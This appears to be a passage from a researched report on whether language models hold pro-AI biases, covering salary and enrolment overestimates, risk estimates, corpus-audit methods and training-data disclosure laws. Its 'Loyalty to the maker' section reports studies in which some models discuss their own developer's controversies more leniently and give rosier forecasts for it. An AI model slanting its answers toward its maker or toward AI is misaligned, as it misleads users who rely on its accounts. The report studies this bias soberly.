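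The salary test does have correct answers. Trabelsi and colleagues took 1,002 AI jobs from US visa applications for skilled foreign workers and matched them with 1,002 other jobs by year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated pay by 7.5 percentage points more for the AI jobs than for the others. Every model showed a gap, ranging from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

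In a follow-up with 495 of the matched pairs, the team changed only the job title. The AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%, while the real pay difference between the jobs was about 2.7%. This is good evidence that the title inflates the estimate. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the word "AI", because the whole title changed and some AI titles may also sound more senior.

A third test used university records. The models estimated how many degrees and other awards a programme gave out in a year, given the previous year's number. Relative to the real numbers, the estimates were 28% higher for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes. New programmes may explain part of this gap. About a third of the records showed no awards, and the gap shrank to 15% among programmes with a record from the year before.

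AI's real growth can't easily explain these errors, because the team compared the estimates with actual outcomes. Stale data is also a poor explanation, since a corpus written mostly before ChatGPT should make a model underestimate the AI boom, but these models overestimate it.

Promotional writing would produce errors in the observed direction. Accurate journalism might too, because it covers record pay packages for star AI researchers more than ordinary AI engineers' salaries. Trabelsi and colleagues offer training data only as a possible cause. Their results fit the first prediction but do not show that the corpus is responsible.

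An earlier version of their paper suggests that models may associate AI with prominence more than with quality. The team measured how closely 12 downloadable models' internal representations of 14 academic fields matched phrases such as "The leading academic discipline". AI came closest on average, but it also came closest to negative phrases such as "The most disappointing academic discipline". A corpus that discusses AI constantly, whether favourably or not, could have this effect. However, earth science usually came second and gets no comparable publicity, so the measure may reflect something other than how often a field is discussed.

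The earlier version also found that closed commercial models exaggerated AI salaries about 2.4 times as much as downloadable ones, which might reflect commercial influence in post-training. That gap does not appear in the current version, where the four closed models average 7.0 points and the seven downloadable ones 7.8, although DeepSeek's model accounts for much of the second figure.

### Attitudes to general AI

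Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025), in *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis in Socially Important Issues*, directly asked models 39 questions about their attitudes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The questions covered topics such as excitement, trust, jobs, health care and the chance that AGI would come to dominate people, and each answer was a rating from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). Seven models averaged between 3.32 (Google's Bard) and 4.12 (GPT-4), while three groups of people averaged 2.97.

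The human groups are a weak baseline. They had 134, 132 and 71 members, mostly from Serbia, and the team recruited the first two through university networks. The participants answered in Serbian, while the models answered in English. The models are also old, since the tests ran from 29 December 2023 to 1 January 2024.

A different comparison group could shrink the gap. Converted from a 1–5 scale to a 0–100 scale, the models' scores ranged from 58 to 78, and the people scored 49. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), British respondents rated whether AI would bring more harms (0) or more benefits (100), and their average was 56.7, almost level with Bard. The questions are too different for a firm conclusion. Most of the British respondents also said they were both enthusiastic about chatbots' benefits and worried about their risks.

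Bojić and colleagues' average also combines subjects for which the corpus account makes different predictions. A high score for health care could offset a low one for safety, so the average can't be used to test those predictions separately.

In *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, an article about the study, Bojić recalls a student noticing that commercial models seemed more favourable to AGI than open ones. The published scores don't support this, since GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard average 3.74 and the downloadable Llama, Mistral and Mixtral models average 3.86. Bojić also stresses that the study did not demonstrate deliberate manipulation. The paper mentions positive stories about technology in the training data and developers' fine-tuning as possible causes, but doesn't test either.

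### Regulation

No published study appears to establish whether current models support or oppose AI regulation by default. The closest is *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), a large test of how models write about political issues. It combines 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about", with 212 issues, including AI regulation. The researchers gave eight models 1,000 of the templates for each issue, sampled five responses to each prompt, and had a Llama model classify the responses as for, against or neutral.

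The paper's example of a biased model, one that usually writes negatively about AI regulation, is hypothetical. A related issue, "the societal impact of AI", was among the five on which GPT-4o-mini was most consistently neutral or ambivalent. The eight models behaved very similarly overall, so the other seven probably wrote about it in much the same way.

This seems to conflict with the enthusiasm that Bojić and colleagues found, possibly because the questions took different forms. A model can discuss both sides in an essay but has to pick one number when rating from 1 to 5. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) tested 11 models with 30 prompt variations and found that wording significantly changed the political bias it measured and that restricted answer formats led to unpredictable output.

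The name of an issue can also affect how neutral the answers are. Four of the five issues on which GPT-4o-mini is most neutral concern the "impact" or the "ethics" of something, and these words encourage a balanced essay. The model may be less neutral about "AI regulation", which contains neither word.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. IBTimes UK reports that Gemini and ChatGPT both declined to sign it. People can support regulation without supporting a ban, and developers may train chatbots not to endorse political campaigns, so this anecdote is very weak evidence of opposition to regulation.

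Public opinion would be a demanding baseline for a proper test. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes a poll in which almost three quarters of respondents backed strong regulation and only 5% favoured unregulated development. Balanced answers from a model would be less favourable to regulation than these respondents were.

### Loyalty to the maker

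There is a serious alternative to the corpus account for answers about particular companies. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 prompt templates, including a question about whether the story is a reason to regulate the company more. They then compared how favourably each company's models discussed its own controversies and those of other companies.

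Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more lenient towards their own makers, but found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means complete favouritism. In one response, which the researchers selected as an extreme case, a DeepSeek model denied that an accusation by OpenAI justified more regulation of DeepSeek. The scores combine all the templates and measure favouritism, so they don't show how much regulation a model supports in general.

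Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Value Leakage*. In their prompt, a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

Some models may have interpreted the question as being about the company's own prospects. A second question makes this less likely. In it, the user quotes a social media post expressing doubt that language models can lead to AGI, tags one company at the end, and asks for the probability that any company will succeed. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave more optimistic answers when the user tagged Anthropic.

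As with the Anthropic models that recommended Claude, the cause is more likely to be post-training that teaches a model who made it than the public web, which all these companies train on. But neither study tested this, and Betley and colleagues warn that comparisons between companies are unfair because they developed most of their tests on Claude models.

Favouritism of this kind also can't explain the results on benefits. All 11 of Trabelsi and colleagues' models overestimated AI salaries, including models from companies whose models showed no favouritism in Finke and Casper's study. The explanation needs to be something the models share. It could be training data drawn from the same web, or similar post-training, perhaps by developers who all gain if people think well of AI.

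### Catastrophic risk

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. AI researchers had answered the same question in a 2023 survey.

| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
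| Median estimate | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean estimate | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of estimates | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

Whether the models' risk estimates are high depends on the comparison. Their median is twice the researchers' median, but their mean is well below the researchers' mean because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates. Kauk also cites a forecasting tournament in which the estimates of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and subject experts differed by about a factor of ten.

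The models' explanations fit the prediction better than their numerical answers do. Kauk offered four possible causes of a catastrophe: malicious use, competitive pressure, failures within organizations, and loss of control over AI. In 88% of answers, the models chose loss of control, which is the classic plot of AI fiction and a central concern of safety writing.

The prompt may have encouraged that choice. Its description of loss of control mentions AIs that seek power and deceive people. The question is also about the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which sounds more like a takeover than an industrial accident. Kauk took the four causes from a paper on catastrophic AI risks and added them to the survey question. Under the mixture formula, this would also give safety writing more weight in the probability estimate. Kauk used only one English prompt, so the effect of the wording is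 unknown.

The narrow range of answers counts against a simple form of the mixture formula. If each model drew its answers from views as varied as the researchers', its estimates would have the same standard deviation as theirs, 23 percentage points. Averaging five answers per model, as Kauk did, would reduce this to about 10 points, but the actual figure was 4.6. The models therefore don't reproduce the human disagreement, even if their typical answer comes from human writing.

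Two explanations seem plausible. Post-training may concentrate a model's answers on a cautious middle figure, or the answers may come from published surveys. The models' own explanations referred to polls, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of cases. If the answers do come from surveys, training text still shapes them, but through a few well-known documents, and the balance of alarming and reassuring pages would hardly matter.

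Outdated training data doesn't seem to explain the estimates. Newer models were probably trained on more recent text, and their estimates were closer together than those of older models but not higher or lower overall.

More expensive models did give higher estimates, with a typical model's figure rising from 7.0% at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to capability, and Kauk suggests that more capable models may have learned more about what AI systems can do. But they may also have memorized more of the safety literature, and the study can't distinguish these explanations.

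### Whether alarming text spreads further

Some people who worry about AI safety argue that the web biases models against AI. They say warnings of doom get more attention online than reassuring arguments do, which increases their share of the corpus and leads a model trained on it to underestimate the chance that AI will turn out well. They also argue that the model starts post-training with a picture of AI assistants as secretly dangerous, and that this picture influences what it becomes. They propose including more text that presents AI as probably well behaved and its safety problems as solvable.

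The last part of the argument has some experimental support. Tice and colleagues found that their models made better choices when documents about well-behaved AI were added to the training data.

The first part is much less certain. A frightening post with ten million views may be only one page in a crawl. Replies and rebuttals would add more pages, but many would disagree with the post. Popularity can still influence some corpora, for example through Common Crawl's link rankings or the Reddit votes behind WebText.

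Companies also multiply their own text through press releases, and without a count of stances, nobody knows which side's writing gains more.

Even if alarming text does spread further, it would be over-represented only relative to what people believe or write. That wouldn't show that the models' estimates are too high, because nobody knows the true probability of a catastrophe. The argument could still be right about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't fit the results on careers and salaries, where models err in AI's favour, so it may be wrong about AI in general.

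### Which predictions hold

The corpus account makes some narrower predictions in addition to the original three, and the evidence on them is uneven.

| Prediction | Result so far | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Models favour AI on careers, pay and study | Holds | Similar post-training at all companies |
| Models lean towards AI regulation | Untested | None to assess yet |
| Models are more alarmed about catastrophe than researchers | Holds for the median, fails for the mean | Recall of published surveys |
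| Models name loss of control as the main danger | Holds | Wording of the options |
| Models' estimates vary as much as human ones | Fails | Post-training that favours middling answers |
| All models treat a given company alike | Fails | The model's identity as its maker's assistant |

The combination of enthusiasm and concern is harder to explain as a single pro-AI attitude. But a well-informed person might also express both, and the studies used different models and prompts, so the combination is suggestive at best.

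Researchers could test the account more directly by asking the same models about one subject in wording typical of the others. For regulation, they could ask whether licensing rules would slow down AI-powered innovation, whether the law should require developers of large models to hold a licence, and whether governments should license systems that might escape human control. Support for licensing should differ greatly between the three versions if the answers depend on the mix of documents, and only slightly if post-training has given the model a settled position.

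Some models give whatever answer a question implies, which would produce the same differences. Each version would therefore need a counterpart slanted the other way, such as a question about whether licensing rules would make AI-powered products more trustworthy.

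## What corpus audits can and cannot show

A corpus audit counts or classifies what a training corpus contains. The counts of C4's websites and the topic labels for filtered web pages both came from audits. Researchers can also start from a model's answer and work back towards the training text. The table lists the main methods, beginning with the one that gives the weakest evidence about why a model answers as it does.

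| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Counting sites | Each page's web address | Pages and tokens per site |
| Keyword search | A word or phrase | The documents that contain it |
| Classification | A page's text | A topic, author type or stance |
| Tracing wording | A model's answer | Training documents that share its phrases |
| Estimating influence | A model, an answer and training documents | A score for each document's effect on the answer |

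The later methods come closer to the question of cause, but they cost more and still make large errors.

### Counting sites and searching for words

Counting sites takes little computation because a program only has to read web addresses, but some corpora don't keep them. Of the ten corpora that Elazar and colleagues examined, five had addresses, and the Pile did not. Addresses also don't reliably identify who wrote a text, because sites such as Medium host many writers and press releases are reposted on other sites.

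Elazar and colleagues built a keyword index that records which documents contain each word, so searches don't require rereading the whole corpus. Users can combine terms, for example to find documents that contain both "artificial intelligence" and "regulation". But the search matches words regardless of meaning, so a search for "AI" and "jobs" matches both "AI will destroy jobs" and "AI will not destroy jobs".

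Long documents and copies also distort the counts. The longest document in the Pile is a 28-million-token encyclopedia of the social sciences, which probably contains most words an auditor would search for. A match would add one document to a document count but 28 million tokens to a token count. About half of RedPajama's documents are exact duplicates, and that figure excludes lightly edited copies.

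### Why classifiers struggle with rare subjects

A classifier can learn to tell the two sentences about jobs apart, but its errors become a serious problem when the pages of interest are rare, as arguments about AI probably are.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of the pages in a corpus argue about AI. A classifier finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other pages. In a sample of 10,000 pages, this gives:

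| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues about AI | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The classifier labels 95% of the pages correctly, but only 15% of the pages it flags (90 of 585) contain arguments about AI. It flags 5.9% of all pages, almost six times the true share.

If the auditor knows both error rates, a formula recovers the true share:

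true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 1%

The result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. An auditor who assumed a rate of 4.5% would estimate 1.6%, and one who assumed 5.5% would estimate 0.4%. Developers usually measure these rates on a test set, and the rates on the corpus may differ by more than half a percentage point.

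Labelling pages from the corpus by hand is safer. The auditor reads a random sample of flagged pages and another of unflagged ones, then adds up the two parts:

estimate = flagged share × share of those that argue about AI + unflagged share × share of those that argue about AI

Suppose 5.85% of the pages in a corpus are flagged. An auditor reads 400 flagged pages and finds that 62 argue about AI (15.5%), then reads 1,000 unflagged pages and finds one that does (0.1%). The estimated share of all pages that argue about AI is 5.85% × 15.5% + 94.15% × 0.1%, or about 1.0%.

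Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged pages. If the auditor happened to find three missed pages instead of one, the estimate would rise to 1.2%. The auditor can reduce this uncertainty by separating the unflagged pages that contain an AI term from those that don't and reading more of the first group, since most missed pages will be there.

False alarms can also reverse a finding about stance. Suppose 40% of the real arguments favour AI, and a second classifier labels the stance of every real argument correctly. Suppose also that the 495 false alarms are mostly advertisements for "AI-powered" products, and the classifier labels 70% of them favourable. The auditor would then report that 65% of the flagged pages favour AI, even though most of the real arguments are critical.

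Classifiers cause a similar error when they miss one kind of text more often than another, as those used by Ceron and colleagues did. If a classifier found 90% of favourable pages about AI but only half of the critical ones, a corpus split evenly between the two would look 64% favourable.

### Matching an answer to its training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and starts from a model's answer. It searches the complete training data of an Olmo model, including its post-training data, for phrases that appear word for word in the answer. For the largest model covered, that data is 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the tool looks up phrases in an alphabetical index of every position in the training text, much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

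OLMoTrace works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest phrases in the answer that also occur in the training data.
2. It keeps the phrases made of the rarest words, up to one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping phrases and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer, using a standard search formula called BM25.

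An answer of 450 tokens would therefore produce at most 23 phrases and 230 passages before merging.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how relevant the documents were to the answer, on a scale from 0 to 3. With the final settings, the first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. In an earlier round, GPT-4o's ratings had agreed fairly well with a human expert's. These scores show that the documents are often on the right subject, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as causes of the answer.

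OLMoTrace would be most useful for an answer with distinctive wording. If a chatbot repeated a slogan from one company's announcement, the tool could find the announcement and show whether it was in the pretraining or the post-training data. A sentence such as "AI has the potential to improve productivity" is harder to trace because it probably occurs in thousands of documents, and ten random examples would be weak evidence of who usually writes it.

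Paraphrase is a bigger problem, since a model can adopt an argument without copying its words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than the paper's own method on a 100-point measure of how highly the true source ranked. The new names broke long matches into short fragments that appeared in many documents. Rewording an opinion would probably have the same effect.

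### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

Influence functions estimate how a model's prediction would change if its developer removed one document from the training data and retrained the model. Measuring this directly would require a new training run for every document, so researchers estimate the effect from the finished model.

Training on a document changes each of the model's weights slightly. The method compares the changes that would make the document more probable with those that would make the answer more probable:

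influence = changes for the answer × correction × changes for the document

Each set of changes is a list of numbers, one per weight, and the multiplication measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The correction reflects how much changing each weight would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the training data. For a language model, the exact correction is too large to compute, and the competing methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

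In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked these estimates against real retraining. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained certain grammatical patterns or facts. They kept the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences had mattered for those. They then used influence functions to score a sample of about 5 million sentences and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern or fact.

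| What the model had learned | Correct sentences in the top ten, best result |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as the capital of Poland | 35% |

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were less directly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "himself". These looser matches were less helpful for facts. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences named only half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both halves.

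A BM25 word search found the "himself" sentences perfectly but did worse than the best influence function on most other tests. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons between the two approaches also conflict. It also found that redundant and distracting documents, which are both common in industry writing about AI, lower the accuracy of influence estimates.

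The retraining also showed how widely the sources of a model's knowledge can be spread across its corpus. By the team's figures, the Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported well. The retrained model lost only 261 of them, even though the sentences that named both halves of each fact, and many that named one half, had been removed. It presumably inferred the rest from related text. Sindlinger and colleagues chose patterns and facts that seemed to depend on particular sentences. An opinion about AI regulation depends on far more varied text, so influence functions would probably work less well on it.

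Sindlinger and colleagues got their main results by subtracting a sentence's influence on a wrong statement from its influence on the right one. An auditor could still try this with "Governments should license powerful AI models" and "Governments should not license powerful AI models", then see whether company blogs or news reports scored highest. Without such a pair, the method may just return documents about AI. Sindlinger and colleagues cite research in which the standard version picked up general concepts in a question instead of the specific trait being studied.

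The results would need checking with more than one method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. The results would also need checking at scale, because the models in the retraining test were tiny by current standards and the team trained each only once.

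### An adequate audit of views on AI

A large, well-labelled sample would be enough to audit a corpus for views on AI. The auditors would start by writing separate questions about AI's benefits, regulation and risks, with rules for borderline pages. For example, an article that praises a chatbot and never mentions the law has no stance on regulation, while one that weighs both sides of a licensing law is neutral. Counting articles with no stance as neutral would make the corpus look more balanced than it is.

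They would then draw pages from a corpus that includes recent crawls, such as FineWeb or Dolma 3, and divide them by period and type of source. The periods should be based on publication dates rather than crawl dates where possible. Without these divisions, a random sample might contain too little writing from after ChatGPT's release to support conclusions about that period.

Each page needs separate labels for author type and stance. If the same person assigns both, seeing a company's name may affect how they read its argument. One group of readers could therefore label author type while another judges stance with names and logos removed. Two readers should judge the stance of some pages, because a classifier can't measure a stance that people can't agree on.

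The auditors would need up to 385 pages that take a view on AI to estimate the favourable share to within about five percentage points. Separate estimates for each combination of four periods and five author types would require 20 such groups, or up to 7,700 pages, for a single question. If only 15% of flagged pages take a view, as in the invented example, the auditors would have to read about 50,000 flagged pages to find that many. A language model could do the first reading, with people checking a random sample of its work in every group.

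The next step is to decide how much each page counts. For example, a corpus might contain 80 favourable pages of 500 tokens each and 20 critical pages of 3,000 tokens each. The developer might also repeat the source of the critical pages, so that the model trains on them twice.

| Unit | Favourable | Critical | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Tokens in the corpus | 40,000 | 60,000 | 40% |
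| Tokens seen in training | 40,000 | 120,000 | 25% |

All three percentages describe the same text. The last is closest to what the model learns from, but the model may learn less from a page the second time it appears in training. The auditors should publish all three.

Auditors should apply the same labels to the raw crawl, the filtered corpus and the final training mix. If the share labelled favourable were 55% in the crawl and 65% after filtering, the filter would have caused the increase. If it were 65% at every stage, the cause would be the crawler or what people publish.

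Auditors should name their comparison group before they see the results, because choosing it afterwards would let them make almost any corpus look biased or fair. If they are comparing the corpus with public opinion, they could assess the pages using questions from an existing survey, so that the wording matches what people were asked.

Such an audit could rule out a simple version of the corpus account. If a model favoured AI even though favourable text was scarce in its final pretraining mix, the explanation would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in post-training. Abundant favourable text would be consistent with the account, but it wouldn't show that the text caused the model's answers. Showing that would take the missing training experiment.

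### From open corpora to secret ones

An audit of FineWeb would be a reasonable guide to the web pages used to train ChatGPT or Claude, but not to the rest of their training text, whose size is secret. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's description of the data for its Claude 4 models, which includes private data from third parties, work by contractors, conversations from users who agreed to share them, and text that the company generated itself.

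A simple calculation shows how much the hidden part matters:

favourable share overall = web's share of the text about AI × favourable share on the web + hidden share × favourable share in the hidden text

Suppose an audit finds that 60% of web text expressing a view on AI is favourable. If the web supplies 90% of such text in the commercial corpus, the favourable share in that corpus must be between 54% and 64%. If the web supplies half, the share could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

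Synthetic text could be an especially important part of the undisclosed training data, because a model already biased in favour of AI might reproduce that bias when it generates training text for its successor. Licensed news could have the opposite effect. Developers also rarely publish how often they repeat each source, so even a full list of sources would not be enough to work out the proportions used in training.

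### What the law makes developers disclose

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data. One, the European Union's AI Act, requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to follow a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

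The template covers all stages of training. A developer reports the total size of its text data by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The developer must name large public datasets, its own crawlers and the period of collection, and describe the kinds of site it crawled. It must also say whether it used licensed data, user data or synthetic data, and name any models on the market that produced the synthetic data.

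For an audit, the template's most useful requirement is a list of crawled websites. Large companies must name the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from them. For a corpus like C4, which has about 15 million sites, the list would have about 1.5 million names and would include Simon Willison's blog. An auditor could check how many of the domains belong to AI companies, developers or newspapers. But companies don't have to disclose how much content they took from each domain, and the Commission states that the template does not require the exact mix of sources.

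In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported finding only four labelled summaries of training content in a January 2026 search, none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. All six companies have since published some. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The lab also noted that the AI Office was investigating compliance.

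Developers have published more summaries, but with little more detail. The lab reviewed 38 of them for *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) and found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most also did not say which Common Crawl releases they had used, information that would have let researchers examine the same raw pages.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since January 2022. It requires developers to provide a high-level summary of their training data on 12 topics. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that these include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the developer collected them, and whether it used licensed, personal or synthetic data. Developers may give ranges for size. No topic covers the balance of views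 in the data or the share of text from each source.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law in December 2025. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak and to give away trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remained in force. Part of California's defence, as Popular AI reports, is that the summaries help people work out where a system's biases may come from.

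### Two published summaries

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names Common Crawl as a source. Where the European template asks for domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of site instead: academic, patent and technical repositories, legal and government resources, document-hosting services, community and general-interest sites, and regional portals. The synthetic data came from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and some unnamed models. OpenAI ticked neither yes nor no when asked whether it had licensed data commercially, and added a box marked "Other".

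Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly describes the company's crawled text as including technical documentation, open-source software, reference sites, document-sharing sites and mathematics sites. It confirms that the company also used licensed, synthetic and user data, and text from physical documents, but doesn't give the amount of any of them.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
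|---|---|---|
| Latest data | August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Size of text data | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Crawled websites named | None | None |
| Share from each source | Not given | Not given |
| The lab's grade for transparency | C+ | C |
| The lab's grade for usefulness | D+ | D+ |

Neither summary could show whether pro-AI writing is over-represented, because a reader can't calculate the share of any topic, let alone of any stance. The dates show that both companies collected data long after ChatGPT's release, so their corpora could include years of commentary on it. The prominence of technical sources suggests that technology is a large subject, but patents and software manuals rarely contain opinions on AI policy, and neither company's list of site types mentions news outlets or corporate blogs.

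The lab grades how well a developer answers the Commission's questions, but none of them is about opinions, so even a perfectly completed template would not show what opinions the training data contains. A summary is much more useful when the developer trained on public datasets and names them, as Hugging Face did for SmolLM3, because auditors can then download the text and label it themselves.

Companies with secret corpora could do this labelling internally. They could then publish what share of their text about AI is favourable, by subject and type of author, without naming any websites. The template already has optional fields where they could put the figures. Outsiders would have to trust the result unless an independent auditor could check a sample.
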